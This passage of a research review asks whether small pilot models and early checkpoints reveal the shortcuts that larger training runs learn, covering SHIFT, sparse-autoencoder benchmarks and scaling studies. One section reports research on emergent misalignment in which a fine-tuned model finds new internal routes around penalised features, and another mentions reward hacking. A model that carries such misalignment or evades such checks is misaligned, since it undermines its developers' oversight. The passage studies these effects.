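No experiment appears to have shown yet that people can spot a spurious cue this way without knowing what to look for. In the Bias in Bios study, the researchers created the correlation with gender and judged the features themselves, so they already knew the cue. Someone who had never thought about gender would probably have noticed the pronouns and female names on the list of features, but that is a guess, and an especially safe one because gender is such a familiar cue. A real test would hide the cue from the people judging the features and include cues that do not look out of place.

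Later benchmarks don't test this either. Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic measure of how well a sparse autoencoder separates concepts. They train a biased classifier, ablate features without retraining it, and compute

score = (*A*ₐ − *A*₀) / (*A*₁ − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, *A*ₐ is its accuracy after the ablation, and *A*₁ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 1 means that the ablation recovered all the lost accuracy. The SHIFT results above, before retraining, would score about 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

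In one version, a language model replaces the human judge and rates how closely each feature relates to a list of named concepts, such as gender and nurse. After the researchers refined its instructions, its agreement with hand-made labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to miss features related to a concept.

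*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses a faster version, which trains a second classifier to predict the spurious label and ablates the features that matter most to it. In both versions, researchers specify the unwanted concept in advance, so a high score shows that ablating features can remove a known cue, but not that anyone would have discovered the cue.

Karvonen and colleagues also used product reviews, where the two concepts are the product category and whether the reviewer liked the product. This is a harder test for a word list, because reviewers express approval in many ways. Marks suggested using this task to compare SHIFT with deleting words. The benchmark measured how well different autoencoders removed the unwanted signal, but did not include that comparison.

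### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that the SHIFT-based benchmark is unreliable. Using artificial activations made from known features, Chanin compared 35 trained autoencoders with a perfect dictionary. At the benchmark's usual setting of ten ablated features, 11 of the trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect dictionary. With 500 features ablated, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between score and true dictionary quality.

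The benchmark had similar problems with a real language model. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that scores rose on average as autoencoders trained, but Chanin found that scores fell during training for two of four autoencoders at the usual setting.

One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one feature for the spurious cue, so ablating ten also removes nine that the classifier may need. SHIFT avoids that problem because a person decides how many features to ablate. Chanin's results mean that a designer can't rely on the benchmark to decide whether a pilot's dictionary is good enough. They don't cast doubt on the accuracies in the Bias in Bios experiment, which come directly from balanced data.

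Chanin summarizes other discouraging findings from 2025 and 2026. Ordinary logistic regression detects concepts better than classifiers built on sparse features, and prompting steers language models better than sparse features do. In some tests, dictionaries of random features do as well as trained ones. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

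*Position* (2025) argues that the negative results come from tasks in which researchers act on a concept they already know, and that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown ones. Its examples include finding which concepts predict engagement with news headlines. If this is right, it favors using sparse autoencoders on a pilot, where the designer mainly wants to identify the cue. But finding a pattern in headlines is easier than finding which of two inseparable cues a classifier uses, because the headlines vary and researchers can check each pattern against the data.

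Some positive evidence also comes from medicine. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked sparse features while fine-tuning a model on clinical text. Blocking features related to artifacts in the text improved two standard measures of classification performance, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made both worse. Human-readable labels can therefore help separate useful features from harmful ones on a more realistic task than Bias in Bios. The comparison does not show that the artifacts were previously unsuspected.

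### Blocking features during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead removes unwanted directions from a language model's activations throughout fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn the task without them. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, each activation *h* becomes

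*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the directions must already have labels. Its own method changes the weight updates instead of the activations, so the model can still represent the concept.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) independently tested concept ablation fine-tuning on the traces that training on a narrow topic leaves in a model's activations. Removing five directions from the middle layer throughout fine-tuning reduced the traces modestly, but substantial ones remained in every model. These traces are not shortcuts in a classifier, so the result may not carry over to SHIFT. But it does suggest that a few directions in one layer may not contain everything a model has learned about a topic.

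Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide clearer evidence that a model can find a second route. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as giving incorrect financial advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. They first fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice and compared its sparse features with those of the original model. They kept 20 features that could both cause the misbehavior in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features:

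total loss = ordinary loss + *β* × Σₖ max(0, *z*ₖ − *z*ₖ⁰)²

Here *z*ₖ is the activation of feature *k*, *z*ₖ⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. This form is for features that rise with misalignment, and the difference has the opposite sign for features that fall with it.

Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no side effects. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned on bad advice about other subjects.

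This resembles a pilot followed by a longer run, although both models were the same size. The researchers found the features in a model trained for one pass through the data, and blocking them worked well when the next model also trained for one. When training continued for more passes, the misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty.

To find out why misalignment returned, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the one with the penalty. Misalignment still returned, so the model did not need to change those layers to get around the penalty. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with those of the original model removed the misalignment, so the relevant information was already present in that layer. A new search found other features there that could steer the behavior, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower. A list of features from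 a short pilot can therefore be correct but incomplete for a longer run.

### Using SHIFT on a pilot

Suppose a designer plans to train a large classifier on the ambiguous biographies and first trains a small one on Pythia-70M. The designer notices that most of the features listed by the ranking concern gender. The designer cannot copy the ablation to the larger model, because each sparse feature is a direction in one layer of Pythia and has no meaning in another network. Only the label "gender" carries over, and the designer can use it to add biographies of male nurses and female professors to the training data, or to look for gender features in the larger model's own dictionary.

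Changing the data is more robust than ablation when the classifier can infer gender from several cues. An ablation removes only the features that someone has found, so the classifier might still infer gender from first names after losing the features for pronouns. In data balanced by gender, neither pronouns nor names predict profession, so the designer doesn't need to find every sign of gender. Balancing gender doesn't protect against other shortcuts, such as a difference in writing style between nurses' and professors' biographies. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where no balanced data exist and the designer has to rely on ablation.

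Judging relevance is easy in Bias in Bios because a person's gender has no bearing on the correct answer. It is harder in game agents, which need some of the features that cause their errors, such as those for walls or keys. A person following SHIFT would probably judge these features relevant and keep them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently. They also excluded some Gemma features because they could not interpret them. These features respond mainly to the marker at the start of a text, and such features can have large effects.

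The dictionary must also contain the cue, or the list won't include it. Marks and colleagues' method gives a partial warning, because it ranks the autoencoder's error along with the features. If the error has a large effect, the classifier relies on something the dictionary has missed, but the ranking doesn't identify it.

Pretraining probably made this requirement easier to meet. Pythia and Gemma were both pretrained on large amounts of text in which gender and profession vary separately, which could have led them to represent the two separately before anyone trained a classifier. An agent trained from scratch on CoinRun has had no such data, so it may not represent the coin and the end wall separately, and a dictionary trained on its activations could then contain a single feature for both. The designer would also need the compute to train that dictionary. Marks and colleagues could use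 public dictionaries for Gemma, but they had to train their own for Pythia, and they list the initial compute required as a limitation.

Even a correct list from the small classifier would help only if the large classifier used the same cue. In Marks and colleagues' experiment it did, since both original classifiers leaned toward gender. In Karvonen and colleagues' classifiers for the same two professions, the measure *d* is 45% for Pythia and 72% for Gemma, so the smaller model leaned slightly toward gender and the larger one clearly toward profession. Karvonen and colleagues used a different layer of Gemma and found that the batch size (the number of examples per training step) also changed how much its classifier relied on gender.

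## Whether small models learn the same shortcuts as large ones

The small and large classifiers of professors and nurses relied on the same cue in one study and on different cues in another. This comparison involves only two language models, from different families, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size. Experiments that train many models of different sizes on the same data provide better evidence. Small models are good predictors of how a change in the data affects a large model's loss, but worse predictors of which cue the large model uses.

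### How well small runs predict large ones

Developers of language models often compare possible training sets by training a small model on each. Researchers call these small models proxy models, but they are pilots in the sense used here because they inform a larger run. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how well the practice works. They trained models of several sizes, up to 760 million parameters, on each of ten training sets. Six were natural collections, such as Wikipedia articles or books. Selection algorithms produced the other four, including one designed to make models perform badly. On each of six test sets, the researchers compared the small models' losses across the ten training sets with the large models' losses.

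The losses of the small and large models were usually highly correlated, even when the small models had 57 million parameters and used 175 times less compute. (The appendix gives 82 million parameters and 85 times less compute for the same comparison.) The correlation generally fell as the gap in compute grew. The smallest models, which used 370 times less compute, still tracked the large ones on four of the test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

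On HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests, some small models tracked the large ones even though they did no better than guessing. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first, while loss depends on the probability it gives to the right answer. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while a wrong answer stays at 0.5, the loss falls from 2.3 to 1.6 but the model is still wrong. A pilot can therefore help choose data for a task it cannot yet do. It would be less useful for studying goals, which show only in a competent agent.

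Small runs can also give misleading results, depending on how researchers train them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 training sets with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models of up to a billion parameters. They tuned the larger models' training settings separately for each training set, as a developer would. When the small models used standard learning rates (the size of each training step), the rank correlation was below 0.75. In one comparison, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same training set.

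Their explanation starts from a single training step. If *η* is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

change in loss ≈ −*ηa* + ½*η*²*c*

where *a* measures how well the training data's gradient lines up with the validation data's, and *c* measures the curvature of the loss along the step. Suppose one training set has *a* = 1 and *c* = 8, and another has *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss more (by 0.0096, against 0.0079). At 0.1, the second does (0.07 against 0.06). Neither set is better at every learning rate, so a comparison at one fixed rate can pick the wrong one.

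Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, which raised the rank correlation above 0.92. This works for ranking training sets, but it may not suit a pilot meant for inspection, because a model trained with such small steps learns less in the same time and may not yet have learned the proxy.

### Same predictions, different features

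Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, just as a coin-seeking agent and a wall-seeking one behave alike on standard CoinRun levels.

Average losses can hide a difference between small and large models even when some test cases separate the cues. Suppose the cues conflict in 2% of test examples, and the small model follows the shortcut in those cases while the large one does not. This changes their relative accuracy by at most two percentage points. Replacing books with Wikipedia in the training data could easily have a larger effect on both models. And if the difference is the same for all ten training sets, it doesn't lower the correlation, because constant differences don't affect a correlation.

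The same objection applies to using a small model's features to predict a large model's behavior. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that sparse features from smaller language models can effectively predict the actions of larger ones, but the small model's features may just contain enough information about the input to make the prediction. Two models don't need to share a feature for one to forecast the other's behavior, as when a 0.6-billion-parameter model is used to predict reward hacking in a 4-billion one. The pilot proposal does need a shared feature, because the designer changes the environment to remove a particular proxy feature.

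Khaddaj and colleagues came closer to testing why models make their predictions by estimating which training images most affected an image classifier's output. On ImageNet, estimates from a network 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's behavior almost as well as the large network's own estimates did. Both sets were weak predictors, scoring 0.19 and 0.21 where 1 would be perfect. The networks also seemed to depend on many of the same training images. But as with the coin and the wall, a single image can contain both cues, so networks that depend on the same images may still use different cues.

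Another approach compares the models' activations directly. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of models from the same family, including versions of Gemma with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They learned a linear map (plus a constant) from one model's activations to the other's, and used it to move sparse features and other directions between them.

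Probes trained on the small model often worked on the larger one without retraining, and starting from the small model's dictionary cut the compute needed to train a dictionary for the larger model by 30% to 50%. The researchers also transferred steering vectors meant to make the model answer in another language. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations, and shifting the activations along it changes the model's behavior. For some languages, a transferred vector worked about as well as one computed on the receiving model, but for others it worked poorly.

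Features for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning, such as one for food, tended to transfer either well or badly. Many proxies a pilot might reveal, such as a person's gender, concern meaning, so they may transfer badly. Even a feature that transfers may do something new in the larger model. One feature switched off the same component in both models but also switched on another component in the larger one.

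A transferred dictionary is also limited because it can describe only as many dimensions of the larger model's activations as the small model has. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. A proxy that depended on one of these meanings would be missing from the small model's dictionary.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) compares features across model families instead of sizes. It maps activations from four language models into a shared space, trains one sparse autoencoder on them, and compares the lists of inputs that most strongly activate each feature in different models. For 590 features, the median overlap (inputs on both lists divided by inputs on either) was 0.569. At that overlap, two lists of 100 inputs would share about 73.

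The agreement is substantial, but the shared dictionary gives every model the same set of features by construction. The overlap also measures only when a feature is active, not how the model uses it. Two models can both have a feature for gender while only one uses it to guess a profession.

### Predictivity and availability

When several cues predict the right answer, a network does not always favor the most reliable one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. For example, a lake that fills most of a photograph is more available than the small bird on it.

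They studied the two properties with artificial data. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*꜀ for the core feature, the one a model ought to rely on. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and its predictivity *ρ* is the probability that the guess is right. Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean *μy* and variance 1, so a higher *μ* means higher predictivity. The network sees neither number directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

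*x* = *α*ₛ*z*ₛ*w*ₛ + *α*꜀*z*꜀*w*꜀

where *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are random directions of length 1. Increasing *α*ₛ makes the shortcut's signal larger, and so more available, without making it any more reliable.

In one of their settings, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, which correspond to *μ*꜀ ≈ 1.28 and *μ*ₛ ≈ 1.04. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. From these values one can work out that the best possible classifier goes by the sign of

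0.27*z*ₛ + 0.66*z*꜀

The best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. When the two disagree, with *z*ₛ = 1 and *z*꜀ = −1, the weighted sum is −0.39, so the classifier predicts −1, following the core feature. Amplifying the shortcut doesn't change this prediction, because the classifier can scale the signal back down.

When the researchers made the shortcut's signal 64 times as strong as the core feature's, trained nonlinear networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did. With enough amplification, they could rely on it more than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less reliable.

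Hermann and colleagues measured each network's reliance on the shortcut by running it on a grid of 900 combinations of *z*ₛ and *z*꜀. The score ranges from −1, for a network that follows only the core feature, to 1, for one that follows only the shortcut. Shortcut bias is the network's score minus the best classifier's. In the 64-to-1 setting, the bias grew as they added layers.

Linear networks showed little bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. The researchers derived a rule for a wide network with one hidden layer. The network always favors the more available of two equally predictive cues. If the cues differ in predictiveness, it favors the more available one if that cue has the larger product *αμ*. In the example, the shortcut would need a signal only about 1.24 times as strong as the core feature's (1.28/1.04) to be favored. The derivation uses several approximations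 and does not cover deeper networks.

On CoinRun's standard levels, the coin and the long wall both mark the end perfectly, so which one an agent learns could depend on availability, or how easily it can detect each. The wall is much larger, and Hermann and colleagues found that an image classifier favored the larger of two equally predictive shapes in artificial images. When they trained a classifier to recognize birds, shrinking the background or removing its color made it more accurate on birds that appeared against the wrong background. These results may help explain why the CoinRun agent's value function responded to the wall, though the study tested classifiers, not agents. They don't explain the policy's tendency to move right whatever was on the screen.

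The 2020 CoinRun team removed most of the convolutional layers from a standard design to make their network easier to interpret. If depth increases shortcut bias in game agents too, a pilot simplified this way could rely on the intended cue while the deeper full model relied on the shortcut. The depth experiments used simple networks on artificial data, so this is a reason for caution rather than a firm prediction.

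### When size strengthens or weakens a shortcut

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger models can rely on a shortcut that smaller ones mostly ignore. They used two image tasks in which the shortcut worked for most training images but failed for a minority. In one, models had to tell waterbirds from land birds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. In the other, models had to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair color correlated with gender. The researchers weighted the training so that each combination of label and cue (background or gender) counted equally, however rare it was. They also built an artificial task with the same structure.

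The table compares the best smaller models, which could not fit all the training data, with larger models that could. For each model, it gives the error on the group of test examples where that error was highest.

| Task | Best smaller model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Hair color | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error improved with size in all three tasks, so a designer who looked only at the average would have seen nothing wrong.

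Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to memorization. A small model cannot memorize the exceptions to the shortcut, and because those exceptions count heavily in training, it has to learn the core feature. A large model can use the shortcut for most examples and memorize the rest. They argue that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires memorizing fewer examples.

In the artificial data, the shortcut fails for 10% of the 3,000 training examples, so a model that uses only the shortcut has to memorize about 300. The core feature is noisy, and with the researchers' settings the best rule that uses it alone gets about 16% of the examples wrong, which leaves about 476 to memorize. Relying on the shortcut therefore requires less memorization. If the shortcut failed for half the examples, it would leave 1,500 to memorize, and relying on the core feature would require less. This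 matches Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were balanced.

Without extra weight on rare groups, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Size made a difference only once the researchers tried to correct the problem, so a correction that works on a small pilot can fail on a large model. If a designer adds a few CoinRun levels with the coin moved and gives them extra weight, the pilot may learn to go to the coin, while a larger agent may memorize those levels and otherwise keep going to the wall. Generating new levels with moved coins throughout training should be safer, because the agent would have no fixed set to memorize. In the image tasks, discarding examples from the common groups worked better than giving the rare ones more weight.

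A lower loss in the full run would not rule out reliance on shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

A small model may also fail to pick up the shortcut. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In one winning entry, Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt gives ten solved examples, and in all of them good bets win money and bad bets lose it. In the final question, the outcome doesn't match the quality of the bet. For instance, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, so on average he would lose $46.70, but he happens to win.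 The right answer is that he should not have taken the bet.

The smallest models answered roughly at random because they could neither judge the bets nor pick up the misleading pattern. Above roughly 10²² operations of training compute, models began to do worse than chance because they had learned to judge bets by their outcomes. A researcher who inspected one of the smallest models would probably have found no sign of this shortcut.

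The trend later reversed, with the largest versions of PaLM, a Google model family, doing much better and GPT-4 performing well. A series of mid-sized pilots would therefore have shown the problem getting worse just before it went away. Hindsight Neglect also put the misleading pattern in the prompt rather than the training data, so its results show how size affects a model's ability to pick up a pattern, not which proxy a training run will produce.

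Larger models can also depend less on shortcuts. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested language models on questions about which of two things is larger in some respect. Smaller models depended more on cues such as the order of the two things in the question. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger thing was in the position the model tended to choose. Larger models relied more on their numerical knowledge, although order still affected all of them.

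Parameter count may not be the best way to compare a pilot with a full run. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) measured how much the answers of 25 language models depended on their written reasoning steps. This reliance correlated at 0.99 with how accurately the models carried out the steps. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3-4B had almost the same accuracy and the same reliance, while the larger Llama 3.1-8B was lower on both.

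Larger models may rely more on their written reasoning partly because a model that cannot follow the steps cannot depend on them. But among the 12 more capable models, reliance still rose with size on problems where the model had got the steps right. Written reasoning is not a shortcut, so this result may not apply to proxy features. If it does, a designer should choose a pilot by how well it performs the task and not only by its number of parameters.

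### Which error costs more

A proxy learned only in the full run is usually worse for the designer than one learned only in the pilot, as a rough calculation shows.

Suppose varying one more environment factor adds 1% to the cost of the full run, and a serious proxy means repeating the whole run. Varying the factor is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing a repeat. So a designer can reasonably act on a proxy found in the pilot even if small and large models agree only some of the time. The main exception is a change that also makes the task harder to learn, such as removing a cue the agent legitimately needs.

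Suppose inspection finds no proxy in the pilot, but there is a 20% chance that the full model will learn one the pilot could not represent. The expected loss is a fifth of the cost of the full run. Better inspection tools would not reduce this loss, because the pilot doesn't contain the feature. The loss could be much larger if nobody notices the proxy before people start using the model.

Training pilots of several sizes would help, because a proxy that becomes stronger with size is a warning even if it is weak in the largest pilot. But the Hindsight Neglect results show that such a trend can reverse. A designer who finds no proxy in any pilot still needs to test the full model.

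## Whether early checkpoints show the final proxy

A shorter pilot run avoids differences due to model size, but a network may rely on different cues early in training than at the end. Networks usually learn easy cues first, so a shortcut often appears within the first pass or two through the training data. However, networks sometimes drop these shortcuts later, and some proxies need skills that an agent gains only after long training.

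### Why easy cues come first

Colored-MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose color is correlated with the label. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on a version of it to tell digits below five from the rest. The network learned the color quickly, and the digit itself became the dominant cue only later.

Each training step combines adjustments from many examples. If a cue changes many pixels in the same way, the examples that share it produce similar adjustments, which add up, so the network learns the cue quickly. Color, for example, changes every pixel of a digit, while only a few strokes separate a 4 from a 9. Li and colleagues make this precise by showing that, under certain conditions, the directions a simplified two-layer network learns fastest lie close to the main directions of variation in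 the data.

Their theory also predicts that noise hurts the weaker cue more. Let *β* be the strength of a cue and *σ* the strength of the noise. If *β* is no larger than *σ*, the noise hides the cue. If *β* is larger, the squared overlap between the cue and the matching main direction of the noisy data approaches

1 − *σ*²/*β*²

as the dataset grows. For a color cue with *β* = 3*σ*, the overlap is about 0.89, but for a shape cue with *β* = 1.1*σ* it is only about 0.17. In the experiments, adding random noise to the images did increase the network's reliance on color, even though the noise carried no information about the label.

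### Prediction depth

In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), Murali, Puli and colleagues used this order of learning to look for shortcuts during training. They measured prediction depth, which is roughly the number of layers a network needs to classify an input. Baldock and colleagues introduced this measure in 2021.

To compute it, they recorded the activations of a sample of training images at every layer. For a new image, they found the 29 training images with the most similar activations at each layer and took a vote among their labels. If *f*ₖ(*x*) is the result of the vote at layer *k*, the prediction depth of image *x* is

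PD(*x*) = the smallest *k* such that *f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*) for every later layer *i*

If the votes at five layers are bird, cow, bird, bird and bird, the depth is 3. A partly trained network may not yet give a clear answer, so for two-class tasks the researchers left the depth undefined when the vote at any of the last three layers was nearly even (between 12 and 17 of the 29 neighbors for one class).

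They then plotted how many images had each depth. A peak in the first few layers means the network classifies many images by something very simple, which is suspicious if the task is hard even for experts.

Murali and colleagues argue that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the network than the intended one. To test this, they stacked pairs of images, with the intended cue in the bottom image and a shortcut in the top one. Both cues predicted the label perfectly in training, like the coin and the end wall in CoinRun. They trained a network four times on each pairing and then blanked out the top image. The numbers in brackets are the average prediction depths of the separate datasets.

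| Shortcut (top) | Intended cue (bottom) | Accuracy with the shortcut blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 50.48% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters, with a white patch on one class (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

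Guessing would give 50% accuracy. While the shortcut was in place, every pairing scored at least 98.9% on new images, so ordinary testing would have shown no difference between the pairings.

In the last row, the two cues were about equally easy, and the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Which cue the network used depended on its random starting point. When cues are this close in difficulty, a pilot could differ from the full run even if the designer changed only the random seed.

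### Shortcuts visible after one or two epochs

Murali and colleagues also studied more realistic shortcuts. In one, a network had to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a drain in the X-ray shows that someone has already diagnosed the patient. The network's AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.94 when the ill patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not.

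After a single epoch (one pass through the training data), the plot of prediction depths already had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two hardly changed during the rest of training, while the third grew as the network settled on answers for harder images. Heat maps showed the early layers responding to chest drains and irrelevant marks.

In all of the researchers' experiments, the suspicious peak was visible within two epochs. The other datasets included:

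- Japanese characters with a white patch whose position gave away the class. The trained network scored about 8% on characters without the patch, compared with about 98% for a network trained without patches.
- Chest X-rays in which the COVID-19 cases and the other images came from different sources.
- Chest X-rays in which 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one hospital collection and 90% of the healthy images from another.
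- Photographs in which 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. Accuracy was 97.2% in training and 59.9% on test images that reversed the pairing.

The accuracy curves did not show these shortcuts. When the researchers balanced the backgrounds for cows and birds, the depths shifted toward later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%.

An early peak is still only a reason to suspect a shortcut. Ordinary handwritten digits have an average depth of 2.2 without any shortcut, so a designer needs to know roughly how hard the task should be. That is easier to judge for a lung disease than for a video game. The plot also doesn't identify the cue. Murali and colleagues used heat maps to identify it, but Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps can highlight a cue whether or not the model relies on it.

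In a test closer to a low-compute pilot, the researchers also trained a group of linear models on the Japanese characters and measured the uncertainty of their predictions. Average uncertainty was 0.107 with the patch and 1.04 without it, so even very simple models showed that something had made the task too easy.

### Where a shortcut sits in the network

Watching the early layers works best if shortcuts form there. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested where shortcuts form by dividing image classifiers into six blocks of layers. They trained two networks in parallel, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut, and had them share some blocks. By changing which blocks saw which data, they measured how much each block contributed to the errors the shortcut caused.

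No single block accounted for the whole effect. Earlier blocks mostly encoded the shortcut, and most of what the researchers call forgetting the core feature happened in the final layer. But in photographs of celebrities, where gender predicted hair color, the fifth of the six blocks contributed about 60% of the encoding in all four architectures. When the shortcut was a small digit added to the corner of each image, the main contribution came from the second and third blocks in one architecture and from the fourth in the others. A shortcut that takes several layers to recognize, such as a person's gender, might therefore produce no peak in the first few layers.

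When only the final layer learned from clean data and all the other blocks learned from data with the shortcut, the network regained 67% to 88% of the accuracy it had lost to the shortcut. The intended feature was therefore still largely available inside the network, but the final layer had failed to use it when trained with the shortcut. So a designer who finds a coin feature in an early checkpoint can't conclude that the agent will use it.

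The method needs clean and skewed versions of the same data, so it cannot discover a shortcut that nobody suspects. The main results also come from networks pretrained on a large image collection, and they don't show how the shortcut developed during training because they describe only finished networks.

### Using an early model's mistakes

Other methods treat an early model's errors as a sign of what it relies on. If a network has learned that birds on water are waterbirds, it will misclassify the few waterbirds on land. Researchers can then use its mistakes to find examples that contradict the shortcut, even if nobody has identified the shortcut.

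*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trained two networks side by side. The first concentrated on examples that were already easy for it, which pushed it toward the shortcut, and the second gave more weight to examples that were hard for the first. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler method, which trains one network briefly and then trains a new one with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. Averaged over four image and text tasks, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that uses the group label of every training example. The researchers still needed a small set of examples with group labels to choose settings such as the length of the brief run.

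A later alternative is to retrain only the network's final layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson did this with a small set of data in which the shortcut did not predict the label. Their method matched or outperformed more elaborate ones on standard tests, and Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest why. The designer has to know the shortcut to assemble such data, though, so retraining the final layer can repair a model but doesn't help find the shortcut.

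*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes the closest equivalent for game agents, a training method that minimizes the agent's worst expected shortfall in reward, or regret. The method stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese placed at random. All the regret-based methods avoided this when 1% of levels had randomly placed cheese.

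Like ShortcutProbe, these methods can't find a shortcut that never causes errors in training. For instance, the regret-based methods had nothing to amplify when every training level had the cheese in the corner, unless they could move the cheese by editing levels.

### When a network drops its early shortcut

The Colored-MNIST network learned color first and still came to rely mainly on the digit. Li and colleagues explain such changes by treating training as a game in which each example is a player. An example can push the network toward the core feature or toward the shortcut, and its payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss. If the network has already begun to learn the shortcut, their formula can give payoffs like these:

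| The example pushes toward | Network moving toward the core feature | Network moving toward the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If all the examples push the network toward the same feature, no single example gains by switching, so training can settle on either the core feature or the shortcut. The core feature has the higher payoff when every example supports it (1.2 against 0.6). But if the network is equally likely to move toward either feature, the shortcut has the higher average payoff (0.45 against 0.3).

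Within this model, training on the entire dataset at every step favors the shortcut, while training on small random batches favors the core feature. Smaller batches also reduced the reliance on color in the experiments. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network, with no shared neurons, handle the two features, and that each example offers only these two features. Real networks may not divide so neatly. Still, batch size also affected the professor and nurse classifiers, so a designer who changes it to make a pilot cheaper may also change which feature the pilot learns.

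Few reinforcement learning studies have tracked which goal an agent pursues across saved checkpoints. The most useful is *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), in which Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues trained a 15-layer network to reach a piece of cheese on an open 11 × 11 grid. In the run they describe in most detail, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the rest.

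The agent's behavior changed in stages:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top left more decisively, passing through the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

A pilot that stopped in the first stage would have shown an agent that strongly preferred the top left corner. This finding would have been correct for the pilot but wrong for the full run.

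Elliott and colleagues account for the stages with a theory of an idealized learner that weighs regret against complexity. Their measure of complexity is lower when many nearby settings of the network's parameters work about equally well. After *n* episodes, the learner prefers the policy with the lowest value of

*nG* + *λ* log *n*

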